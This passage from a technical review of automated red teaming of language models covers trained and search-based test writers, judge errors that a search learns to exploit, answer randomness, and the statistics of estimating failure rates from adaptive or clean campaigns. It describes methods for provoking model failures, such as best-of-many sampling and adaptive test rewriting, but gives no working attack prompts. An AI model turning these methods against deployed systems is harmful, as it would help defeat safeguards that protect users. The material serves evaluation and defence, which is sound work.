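*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) instead trains the writer to produce each test with a probability proportional to its reward. If there were only two possible tests, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, a writer that maximises its reward would write only the first, while this one would produce them 60% and 40% of the time. The drawback is that it spends some queries on weaker tests.

A lower learning rate preserves variety mainly by delaying success. Tava halved the learning rate in one run, and after 24 updates the writer's tests kept 71% of their original spread in meaning, compared with 55% at the full rate. But only 53% of the tests succeeded, compared with 84%. When each run's success rate was between 50% and 60%, the slower run's tests were less varied, keeping 71% of their original spread compared with 87% for the faster run. The comparison is rough because there was only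 one run at each rate.

A diversity reward can also destabilize training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, it helped some models write more varied and more successful tests, but caused other runs to collapse, leaving models that wrote tests very poorly. A red team that adds this reward should plan for failed runs.

### Improving the tests without retraining the writer

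A system can also learn from results without changing the weights of the model that writes the tests. Wei and colleagues ran such a system on GPT-OSS-20B. It starts with curated prompts in six categories, including reward hacking, data leaks and misuse of tools. A language model expands these into new tests, then repeatedly rewrites them. The system keeps the versions that expose a failure or add something new.

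With the same query budget for every method, the trained model produced 47 validated findings, compared with 23 for AdvPrompter (an automated test generator), 18 for a set of standard templates, 12 for three human experts and 5 for random prompts. If the findings are independent, even the gap between the trained model and AdvPrompter is unlikely to be chance. But AdvPrompter was at some disadvantage, because its designers built it to provoke harmful answers and most of the six categories are about something else.

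The researchers then removed one part of their system at a time.

| Part removed | Findings | Categories with findings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 6 |
| Curated starting prompts | 28 | 4 |
| Category instructions for the writer | 31 | 6 |
| Repeated rewriting | 35 | 5 |
| Keyword matching in the judge | 39 | 6 |
| Comparison of meaning in the judge | 42 | 5 |

The starting prompts mattered most, so the system still depends on material that people prepared. The smaller drops could be due to chance. A fall from 47 to 42 is about half a standard error if the counts vary like independent events.

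It is not entirely clear how the study counted its prompt budget. With no cap, the system made 52 findings at an efficiency of 1.1 per hundred prompts, which implies about 4,700 prompts in total. With a cap of 1,000 prompts, it made 47 findings, which matches the reported efficiency of 4.7. But the cap covers only the prompts the system keeps after discarding weak ones, so it may have sent more than 1,000 to the target. The paper also reports its main discovery rate per hour rather than per query. At the reported speed of 120 tests a minute, 1,000 prompts take about eight minutes, yet the discovery curves run for 20 hours. Human validation may account for some of that time. Given this uncertainty, 4.7% is best treated as an upper estimate when comparing these results with another method's discovery rate.

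### Trained writer or candidate pool?

Huang and colleagues did not test a search of a candidate pool, and the trained generator in Lee and colleagues' comparison learned offline. Neither group compared pool search with a generator trained online, so the choice between them depends on what each one needs.

| | Search of a pool | Offline writer | Online writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries before it is useful | About 50 random tests | 140,000 per target | About 2,000 to 18,000 per task |
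| Ready-made inputs | Tens of thousands to a million candidates | A large set of relevant conversations | A few opening conversations, or one |
| Computing | Three hours on one graphics card for 20,000 queries | Training a 4-billion-parameter model for each target | Training a model while testing |
| Main weakness | The pool may contain few failures | The past conversations may not resemble the failure | Tests become alike, and rare failures give it little to learn from |

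Every message sent during online training is also a test, so some of the training queries find failures. Tava's three runs each had 36,864 training tests, and 34%, 17% and 25% of them succeeded, respectively, although few did at the start and the target was learning to resist. A red team that saves these results gets thousands of failures, many of them similar, before the writer is fully trained. The runs used a writer with 14 billion parameters, and each job took one data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. The pool searches by Lee and colleagues ran on a consumer card.

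When very few queries are available, the pool is the better choice. In the *ProEval* experiments, a search with a surrogate model was limited to 100 queries and found its first failure within about four tests. An online writer could use those 100 queries for three groups of 32 messages. If its first messages each had a 1% chance of succeeding, there would be about a 38% chance that none of them succeeded and the writer had nothing to learn from.

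## Errors in the judge and randomness in the answers

An adaptive search uses the judge's verdicts on earlier tests to decide what to test next, so a wrong verdict does more harm than in a fixed test, where it only changes the count by one. In either case, a red team that saved the answers can correct the count later with a better judge, but it can't recover the queries that an adaptive search used to follow up a mistake.

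### How many of the findings are real

Suppose 1% of answers to random tests are failures, and the judge flags 95% of failures and 1% of good answers. In 10,000 tests, the judge flags 95 of the 100 failures and 99 of the 9,900 good answers. Fewer than half of the flagged answers are failures, even though the judge classifies about 99% of all answers correctly.

In general, if p is the share of tests that really fail, s the share of real failures the judge flags, and a the share of good answers it flags by mistake, then

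share of findings that are real = sp / (sp + a(1 − p)).

The table applies this to 10,000 tests with the same judge.

| Tests that really fail | Real findings | False findings | Share of findings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 30% | 2,850 | 70 | 98% |

If a search raises the share of tests that really fail from 1% to 30%, few of the failures it reports will be false, provided the judge still wrongly flags only 1% of good answers. But a search that learns from the judge can make that error rate much higher.

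### How a search learns the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge treats every apology as a concession. It will wrongly flag a chatbot that says "Sorry for the confusion, but Jupiter is the largest". Suppose also that 1,000 inputs in a pool of 100,000 cause real failures, scattered over many subjects, and that the judge wrongly flags 990 of the 99,000 good answers, all of them replies to users who sound hurt. On a random sample, this judge flags 1% of good answers by mistake, as before.

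The objections from hurt users have similar embeddings, so each false flag raises the surrogate's forecast for the others. The surrogate has no way to separate false flags from real failures, and the false flags are easier to predict because the real failures are scattered. A search with 1,000 queries could end with more than 900 findings, almost none of them real. A bandit would likewise send more queries to a category where the judge wrongly flags 10% of answers than to one where 5% of answers are real failures.

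Missed failures also mislead a search. If the chatbot concedes in words the judge doesn't recognise, the surrogate records a pass and predicts a lower chance of failure for every similar objection.

Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, measured how often answers flagged by an automatic judge are real failures. They ran five test methods on four open models, using 100 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench. Human labellers rated 1,437 of 6,642 flagged answers, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper prints this share as 78%, but also reports that the lowest harm ratings were the most common.) The labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model complied, even if its information was wrong, so inaccurate answers don't explain the low figure.

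One of the five methods makes up to 10,000 tries at each request and keeps the answer that a judge scores as most harmful. In the comparison the paper highlights, this method had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flagged answers that were actually harmful. Human ratings of harm also stayed roughly flat as the searches went on, so later tries were not clearly producing more harmful answers.

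Stopping at the first flagged answer makes false findings more likely. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, report that their search succeeded on every test goal for all 36 target models, with a median of 24 queries per goal. They caution that the judge guiding the search also produced the reported rate, and that the search stops as soon as this judge flags an answer. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of good answers at random, the chance of at least one false flag in 24 such answers is 21%, and at 5% it is 71%. A success rate of 100% could therefore include many goals that the search never reached.

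### Seven test writers and seven judges

Zhang and colleagues studied how much the choice of judge affects a search. They ran CART 49 times against Kimi K2.6, pairing each of seven models as test writer with each of the same seven as judge. The choice of writer explained 73.9% of the variation in discovery rate, and the choice of judge explained 5.6%. The other 20.5% comes from particular pairings and from chance. They can't separate these two sources because they ran each pairing only once.

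GPT-5.5 had an average discovery rate of 57.8% as a writer, while the other six writers averaged between 12.7% and 25.8%. Without GPT-5.5 as a writer, the same calculation attributes about 40% of the variation to the writer, 22% to the judge and 38% to the remainder. The judge's share in the full experiment is therefore small partly because GPT-5.5 had a much higher discovery rate than the other writers.

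The table shows the discovery rate with each judge. In the stored-prompt control, all seven judges scored the same answers from Kimi to a fixed set of prompts. The averages for the other six writers are calculated from the published results.

| Judge | Stored prompts | Average with six other writers | GPT-5.5 as writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.1% | 15.5% | 27.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.5% | 22.0% | 41.7% |
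| GPT-5.5 | 4.1% | 24.8% | 51.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.8% | 21.8% | 66.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.0% | 13.6% | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 18.8% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 4.1% | 19.8% | 77.0% |

With GPT-5.5 as the writer, the discovery rate ranged from 27.7% to 77.0% depending on the judge. This range reflects more than differences in strictness, because the judge also influences which tests are written. CART uses the judge's verdicts to pick the next risk category, and the writer sees the judge's scores and reasons before writing the next test. Once two judges disagree about a test, the tests they score afterwards may differ too. A lenient judge can therefore raise the discovery rate both by flagging more of the same answers and by steering the search towards answers it will flag.

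The table suggests that the search path matters. Grok was the strictest judge on average with the other six writers, but it flagged two thirds of the tests in its run with GPT-5.5. GLM was more lenient than Grok with the other writers and much less likely to flag tests from GPT-5.5. Chance could explain some of these reversals, since each figure comes from one run.

Zhang and colleagues measured judging separately from the search by having six other models review the same 282 cases from a run in which Kimi was writer, target and judge. The reviewers agreed with the original pass or fail verdict in 98.9% of 1,692 reviews, and accepted the whole judgement, including its reasoning and evidence, in 97.5%. They accepted only 89.7% of the judgements about whether the target had expressed the right amount of uncertainty.

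This check is reassuring about that run, but it didn't cover the runs where the discovery rates diverged most. In the table's experiment, Kimi flagged 17.5% of its own tests, and most of the rest may have been easy passes. The reviewers were also language models, so they may share the original judge's mistakes. They also saw its verdict after making their own assessment. The stored prompts are a weak test too, because no judge flagged more than 5.5% of the answers. A better test would have all seven judges score every case from the seven GPT-5.5 runs. With 285 cases per run, that would take about 12,000 extra judgements and no queries to the target.

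Zhang and colleagues also point out that the discovery rates in these seven runs changed by at most 1.5 percentage points between case 225 and case 285. This shows little about accuracy, because a cumulative rate moves slowly once it includes many cases. At 270 cases, a new batch of 15 with a rate 20 points higher would raise the cumulative rate by only about one point. Although the rates had settled, they differed between runs by as much as 49 points.

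### Remedies for judge errors

Lee and colleagues suggest raising the score at which an answer counts as a failure. This removes false findings if real failures tend to score higher than false ones. Schwinn and colleagues tested whether they do by measuring AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen real failure above a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For one judge on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the test method, so no threshold would have separated real failures from false ones well.

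Those figures probably understate how well judges do on ordinary answers, because the researchers labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which leaves out the easy passes. But a red team reviewing its findings faces the same kind of sample, so the figures are still relevant.

If a red team using Lee and colleagues' method decides to count only scores above 0.5, it should also raise the cap in the reference value for expected improvement from 0 to 0.5. Otherwise the search will still count answers that score 0.1 as improvements.

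A red team can also have a second judge check the findings without giving its verdicts to the search. If the second judge has the same error rates as the first but makes independent mistakes, it would keep about 90 of the 95 real findings in the random-testing example and only one of the 99 false ones. If it makes the same mistakes as the first, it would keep all 99 false findings. Schwinn and colleagues found that judges often share mistakes. One judge correctly classified 54% of a balanced set of answers, but only 17% of those that the other three judges had all got wrong. Averaging the judges' scores didn't reliably bring them closer to the human ratings.

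Ziakas and colleagues trained their test writers with the judge Llama Guard and measured success with different judges, a separation they call "essential to prevent result inflation". One of these judges counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a failure, so an irrelevant answer could count too. They left out verdicts from GPT-4o because it often marked successful tests as harmless. That may be justified, but dropping a judge that gives lower success rates can also inflate the results, so a red team should choose its final judge before seeing the findings.

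The most direct check is to have people label a sample of the findings. Suppose a search flags 2,000 answers and a person labels a random sample of 200, which takes a little over three hours at one a minute. If 120 are real, then about 60% of all the findings are, with a standard error of 3.5 points, so the search found about 1,200 real failures. The team should sample each large category or cluster separately, because the false findings may all be in one of them. It should also check some findings early, so that if the first 20 about hurt users are all false, it can correct the judge's instructions before using the rest of the budget.

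A sample of the findings can't show how many failures the judge missed. A sample of the passes would, but it takes many more labels when failures are rare. In the example with 10,000 random tests, the 9,806 passes include only five missed failures, so 200 random passes would probably contain none.

Lee and colleagues' idea of rationing human labels could take two forms. A person could act as the judge, and the query budget would be the number of answers that person can label. At the labelling speed assumed earlier, one person could label 2,400 answers in five working days, far fewer than the 20,000 tests in their main experiments but many more than the 100 in the *ProEval* searches. The alternative Lee and colleagues suggest is to combine human scores with a classifier's. For instance, the target could answer many inputs, the classifier could score every answer, and a surrogate could use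 these scores to predict which answers a person would call failures. The person would then label only the answers most likely to be failures and those with the most uncertain predictions.

### Answers that change from one try to the next

As noted earlier, the same input can pass once and fail the next time. If a share θ of the answers to an input are failures and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n tries is

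1 − (1 − θ)^n.

If a chatbot reveals Jupiter in one answer out of ten, a red team has a 10% chance of seeing the failure with one try and a 41% chance with five, and it needs 22 tries to reach 90%. If it sends each input only once, it will miss nine out of ten failures of this kind.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often verdicts change. He sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four *temperatures*, a setting that controls how random the word choice is. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts across their 20 answers. Even at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), 5% to 12% got different verdicts across the five runs. Larsen attributes these last changes partly to small differences in how graphics processors do arithmetic.

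For one model at temperature 0, the judge alone caused at least 9 of the 81 changes. The two judges that Larsen used agreed on 89.1% of answers. A red team can check for noise in the judge by sending it a saved answer again, which takes no query to the target.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the verdict from the full set of answers 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends one answer per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. These sample sizes suit an evaluation of the model's usual behaviour, but a red team looks for rare behaviour. If an input causes a failure once in ten tries, a single answer will usually match the usual verdict and miss the failure.

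### Repeating an input or trying a new one

When queries are limited, trying an input a second time uses a query that could have tested a new one. Suppose 5% of the inputs in a pool fail in one answer out of ten and the rest never fail. Testing 1,000 different inputs once would find five failing inputs on average (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.1). Testing 200 inputs five times each would find about four (200 × 0.05 × 0.41). New inputs do better because repeated tries sometimes fail on an input already known to fail.

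An input that has passed is also slightly less likely to fail than an untested one, if nothing else distinguishes them. In this pool, a new input has a 0.50% chance of failing on its first try, while an input that has passed once has a 0.45% chance of failing on its next. A surrogate can reverse this ranking if similar inputs have failed, since a passed input close to several failures may be more likely to fail than a new one far from any. Repeats are the only choice when the team must test a fixed list and has already tried everything on it.

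Repeating a test is more useful after a failure. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) runs each test several times with different random seeds to estimate how often it succeeds, then uses the estimates to improve the instructions for the model that writes the tests. Repeats can also expose a random mistake by the judge. If the judge flags 1% of good answers at random, a harmless input has an 18% chance of being flagged again in 20 repeats, while an input that really fails one time in ten has an 88% chance from real failures alone. Repeats can't expose a systematic mistake. For example, a judge that treats apologies as concessions will flag the next apology too.

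### A surrogate that allows for noise

The Gaussian process described earlier treats each score as exact. *Replication or exploration?* (Binois, Huang and colleagues, 2017) explains how to include noise and repeated tests. Let r be the variance of the noise in one score and a the number of times the red team has tried an input. The program replaces that input's scores with their average and adds r/a to the input's diagonal entry in the covariance table K.

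With one tested input, average score ȳ, and correlation ρ with an untested input u, the forecast becomes

mean(u) = m + ρw(ȳ − m), variance(u) = s²(1 − ρ²w), where w = s² / (s² + r/a).

The weight w is 1 when there is no noise, and it falls towards 0 as the noise grows. More repeats bring it back towards 1.

In the earlier example, the prior mean m was −0.8, the prior standard deviation s was 0.5, and an objection scored 0.4. Without noise, the chance that a close rephrasing fails rose to about 90%. If a single score has a noise standard deviation of 0.5, w is 0.5 and the chance that the rephrasing's average score is above 0 rises only to 25%. If four tries average 0.4, w is 0.8 and the chance is 59%. The noise term also keeps a single pass from lowering the predictions for nearby inputs too far. Without noise, one score of −0.9 cut a neighbour's predicted chance of failing from 5% to about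 2 in 100,000, but with this noise the chance falls only to 1.4%.

Binois and colleagues show that averaging repeated scores for the same input loses no accuracy in the forecast if the noise levels are known. The main computation then grows with the cube of the number of different inputs instead of the number of tests. For 200 inputs tried five times each, it takes about 1/125 of the work needed to treat all 1,000 scores separately. Their method also chooses between repeating an old input and trying a new one, according to which most reduces the average uncertainty over the whole input space. It repeats an old input when the noise at new inputs is high enough.

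A red team can't adopt that rule unchanged, since it needs accurate forecasts near failures but can leave harmless areas uncertain. Noise also differs between inputs. If an input fails with probability θ and the judge returns 1 or 0, the variance of one verdict is θ(1 − θ), which is 0.25 for an input that fails half the time and 0 for one that always passes. Larsen found that verdicts on Llama 3.1 8B varied most for requests about copyrighted text, where 89% of 112 requests were unstable, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. A surrogate that assumes equal noise everywhere would give the copyright results too much weight and the self-harm results too little.

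### What three answers per prompt miss

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested two models on the same 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, first with a few answers per prompt and then with many. With three answers per prompt at temperature 0, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989, where 1 is a perfect safety score. With 100 answers per prompt, Gemma failed in 19.5% of its 9,000 answers and GPT-OSS in 7.8%.

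Repeated testing also reduced the number of prompts with no failures for every model in the study. This is expected, because a prompt that fails one time in ten has only a 27% chance of failing at least once in three independent tries, but is almost certain to do so in 100.

The gap in average scores must have another cause, because three answers per prompt give a noisier estimate of the average failure rate than 100 do, but not a systematically lower one. Broadwater's scoring rule gives 1 point for a safe answer, half a point for an answer that fails to refuse a harmful request clearly, and 0 for harmful or incoherent text. Under this rule, the 9,000 answers give Gemma about 0.88 and GPT-OSS about 0.92, well below their shallow scores. One possible explanation is that the answers were judged differently in the two phases.

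The gap between the models also depends on what the judge counts as a failure. If only harmful answers count, Gemma's failure rate is 5.4% and GPT-OSS's is 1.3%, a ratio of about four. Counting answers without a clear refusal raises the ratio to eleven, and counting incoherent answers as well lowers it to 2.5. Most of Gemma's failures were unclear refusals, and most of GPT-OSS's were incoherent text. Under the judge's instructions, even a safe reply to a harmful request counts as a failure if it doesn't refuse explicitly. More repeats would make these rates more precise, but the red team would still have to decide which kind of answer to look for.

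## What the number of failures found does and does not show

On Bloom's questions, random tests made BlenderBot fail 0.8% of the time, while Lee and colleagues' edited tests made the same chatbot fail 39.1% of the time. An adaptive search concentrates its queries on inputs likely to cause failures, so its discovery rate can be far higher than the model's *failure rate*, the share of ordinary uses in which the model fails.

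### From discovery rate to failure rate

Suppose 1% of the messages that a chatbot receives dispute one of its correct answers, and it gives in to half of them. Call these messages group A. The other 99%, group B, lead to a bad answer one time in a thousand. The failure rate is then

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.6%.

A search that has learned this pattern might spend 90% of its queries on A. Its discovery rate would be

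0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 45%,

which is 75 times the failure rate. The red team can correct for this by multiplying each result by its group's share in real use divided by its share in the test. The weight is 0.01/0.9 = 1/90 for results from A and 0.99/0.1 = 9.9 for results from B, so the estimate becomes

0.9 × 0.5 × 1/90 + 0.1 × 0.001 × 9.9 = 0.6%.

This estimate is right on average but can be far off in a single run. With 1,000 queries, the search sends only 100 to B and finds a failure there in about one run out of ten. The estimate is about 0.5% in a run without such a failure and about 1.5% in a run with one. The table shows how the split of 1,000 queries affects the precision of the reweighted estimate.

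| Share of queries sent to A | Failures found | Discovery rate | Standard error of the estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (random testing) | 6 | 0.6% | 0.24 points |
| 14% | 71 | 7.1% | 0.11 points |
| 83% | 415 | 42% | 0.24 points |
| 90% | 450 | 45% | 0.31 points |

The search that finds the most failures gives the least precise estimate, worse than random testing. Sending 14% of the queries to A gives the most precise estimate. This split follows *Neyman allocation*, which makes each group's share of the queries proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its results. Random testing would need about 4,500 queries to match this split's precision.

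Reweighting does not work if the search always tests the top-ranked input, because it divides by the chance that the search would choose an input, and that chance is zero for every input below the top. If all 1,000 queries had gone to A, the results would be the same whether B never failed or failed one time in twenty. After its first 50 random tests, Bayesian red teaming chooses nearly all its tests this way.

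A red team can estimate the failure rate by reserving some queries for inputs drawn at random from the pool. With 1,000 queries, it might use 200 for the estimate and report the failures from the other 800 as discoveries. The estimate is rough, because 200 random tests give a standard error of 0.55 percentage points when the rate is 0.6%. The team can also reweight the results of a bandit that chooses at random, such as Thompson sampling, if the program records each category's chance of selection at every step. Without reweighting, a discovery rate is not an estimate of prevalence, as Zhang and colleagues warn about CART.

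### Choosing tests to measure the rate

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, turned this kind of reweighting into a method for measuring a model's average error with few labels. The program chooses each test at random, but with a higher probability for inputs on which a surrogate predicts a larger error. It then estimates the average error over the pool as

(1/M) Σ vₘLₘ, where vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1).

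N is the size of the pool, M is the number of tests, Lₘ is the error on the m-th test (in red teaming, 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass), and qₘ is the probability with which the program chose that input from the N − m + 1 that remained. If all remaining inputs were equally likely to be chosen, the last bracket is zero and the weight is 1. An input that was ten times as likely to be chosen as under equal probabilities gets a weight of about 0.1, as long as the tests cover only a small part of the pool. Once the program has tested the whole pool, every weight is 1, because there is no sampling bias left to correct. Kossen and colleagues also give every input a minimum probability, so that no single result gets an enormous weight.

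On image classifiers, the method needed about a quarter as many labels as random testing on the easier datasets and about half as many on a harder one. Without the weights, the same kind of selection overestimated the error. The method did worse than random testing when it used one classifier's own uncertainty as the surrogate, because the classifier was confident about some of its mistakes.

Red teams should be careful about copying the selection rule. For yes-or-no results, choosing inputs in proportion to their predicted chance of failing is no more precise than random testing (the 83% row of the table). Kossen and colleagues measured savings for accuracy, which is a yes-or-no score, but they compared median errors, which don't reflect occasional large ones.

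Recent work applies the idea to language models. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* uses the same weights, and *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) takes its name from the allocation rule above. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) adds easily obtained predictions of the results. The program then collects the harder-to-obtain labels where those predictions are likely to be wrong.

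### Measuring on real conversations

All these estimates describe the candidate pool. To estimate the failure rate in real use, the red team needs to know how common each kind of input is, which outsiders rarely know. A developer can sample real conversations instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) drew a uniform sample of past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer from each, and had a new model write a replacement. A grader then measured how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred.

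For comparison, they used real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, similar to those a red team collects. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of comparable cases. Predictions from the difficult prompts were correct in 54%, little better than chance.

The simulation also makes large errors. Its worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000, a 21-fold underestimate. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. The predictions for GPT-5.4 were not significantly better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

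OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases, and says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Red teaming is therefore still needed for rare failures. Outside evaluators can run the simulation on public conversations, but with 100,000 of them the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

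### What finding nothing proves

Suppose a red team tests n random inputs and none of them fails. If the failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate for which that chance is still at least 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The red team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below this bound. After 520 clean tests, the bound is 0.57%. A service with a million conversations a day could then still produce 5,700 failures a day.

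This bound does not apply to an adaptive search, because the formula assumes n independent tests and an adaptive search chooses each test based on earlier results. A search with a bad surrogate could use 1,000 queries on harmless inputs and find nothing, whatever the failure rate elsewhere. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared record.

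Even one clean campaign can be good evidence, if campaigns of that kind usually succeed against unsafe models and rarely against acceptable ones. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign finds a failure in an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable model. After n clean campaigns, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of

[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one clean campaign divides the odds by nine. If q₀ is 85%, the odds fall by only a third, because the campaign would probably have found something in either model. Kaur chose these rates as illustrations. Real rates are hard to measure, q₀ even more so than q₁. Measuring q₁ takes a reference model known to fail, and Kaur says almost no laboratory reports the result.

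The same formula applies to a fixed set of independent prompts, with the two failure rates in place of q₁ and q₀. If the unsafe rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, finding no failures in 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.77, which is weak evidence of safety. Reducing those odds to a fraction τ of their starting value takes about −ln τ / (p(1 − r)) tests without a failure, where p is the unsafe rate and r is the acceptable rate divided by p. The table gives Kaur's exact figures for r = 0.5.

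| Unsafe failure rate | Clean tests needed to rule it out with 95% confidence | To cut the odds tenfold | To cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

Kaur compared these numbers with eight public test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% if nothing fails, but none can rule out 0.1%. Comparing two models takes more prompts than bounding one model's failure rate. A suite would need about 3,700 prompts per model to detect reliably that one model fails half as often as another with a 1% failure rate. The eight suites would detect that difference 15% to 59% of the time.

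Many prompts are variations on a template, so a set of them carries somewhat less information than its size suggests. If prompts come in groups of ten and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. Kaur also found that prompts from two of the suites had little in common with 9,089 real user queries, so a clean result on those suites is not evidence about ordinary use without some further argument. The suites might resemble attackers' messages more closely, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such messages to compare them with.

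Kaur also finds that, at a 1% rate, a run of 520 prompts with no failures carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. Both runs favour the acceptable model, because the unsafe model should fail about five times in 520 prompts and the acceptable one between two and three times.

Kaur concedes that the limits on clean results are an argument against campaigns that cannot tell safe models from unsafe ones, not against red teaming as a whole. Kaur also accepts that a reproducible failure shows the model can fail in that way, however many clean tests there are.

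### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a published success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. They argue that comparing two rates makes sense if the underlying probabilities are comparable (*conceptual coherence*) and each rate measures its probability accurately (*measurement validity*).

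In one published comparison on the open model Llama 2 13B, a new test method had a success rate of 89% and an older one had 31%. The new method collected 392 answers to each request and kept the one that scored as most harmful, while the older method collected only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer succeeds at least once in 392 independent tries 98% of the time, so the gap may be weak evidence that the new method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such a comparison to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

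They then tried 160 unaltered requests on the 7B version of the same model, with 50 answers to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was a success. An earlier study of 17 dedicated methods, which also allowed about 50 tries, had reported 88% for the best method on this model and less than 60% for most. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Still, any method that counts the best of K answers should have to beat K plain repeats of the same request.

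A success rate on those 160 requests can also fail to measure safety, because many of them are harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, though their designers meant every one to break the providers' rules. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were fine. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category as a weakness of OpenAI's models.

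Judge errors can also make models with the same failure rate appear to differ. In one of their examples, two models each fail half the time and the judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of good answers from the first model, and catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% from the second.

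Chouldechova and colleagues do not apply their argument to all red teaming. Much red teaming serves as an "existence proof" that produces examples of bad behaviour and surprises that nobody thought to test for, without any claim about how often they occur.

Sometimes a team only wants to know which of several models is best. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) selects inputs to label where the leading candidates disagree most, which cut the number of labels by up to 82% compared with the strongest alternative. The method needs every model's answer to every input, so it doesn't reduce the number of queries.

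### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A model can pass every test in a small evaluation and still fail after release, because users send it far more inputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this risk from each input's *elicitation probability*, θ, the share of answers to that input that show the behaviour. Their method has four steps:

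1. Estimate θ for each of a few hundred or thousand random inputs.
2. Convert each θ into the score −ln(−ln θ).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to ln n, where "one in n" is how rare a score that high is.
4. Extend the line to larger n.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in samples. Suppose one input in 100 has a θ of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a θ of at least 1%. Then −ln θ falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, when n grows tenfold. If the line continues, −ln θ is 3.07 for one input in 10,000 and 2.05 for one in 100,000, so θ is about 5% and 13%. From a thousand inputs, none with a θ above about 1%, we would therefore predict that a release with 100,000 inputs will include one that fails about one time in eight.

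Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on 100,000 machine-written questions about each of 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest θ among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a bell curve fitted to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so a minority of very large misses must account for much of the average error. They were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

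Most of these experiments calculated θ from the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of one specific answer, which requires grey-box access. To estimate θ from outputs alone, the researchers sampled 100 answers per input, and 500 where too few inputs had shown the behaviour. In that smaller experiment, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the highest θ would exceed 0.5. But sampling 100 answers for each of 1,000 inputs takes 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing this number by no longer sampling inputs that are unlikely to be among the top ten.

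The forecasts can also help divide a red team's budget. Given two test writers, one of which needs more compute than the other, they correctly predicted which would find the higher θ for the same compute 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the writer that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

This kind of forecasting requires inputs drawn at random from the same source as those the model will receive after release. Failures found by an adaptive search cannot be used to fit the forecast, because nobody knows how rare each one is. The forecasts also do not account for users who change their messages after seeing the model's answers.

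### Searches that keep track of probability

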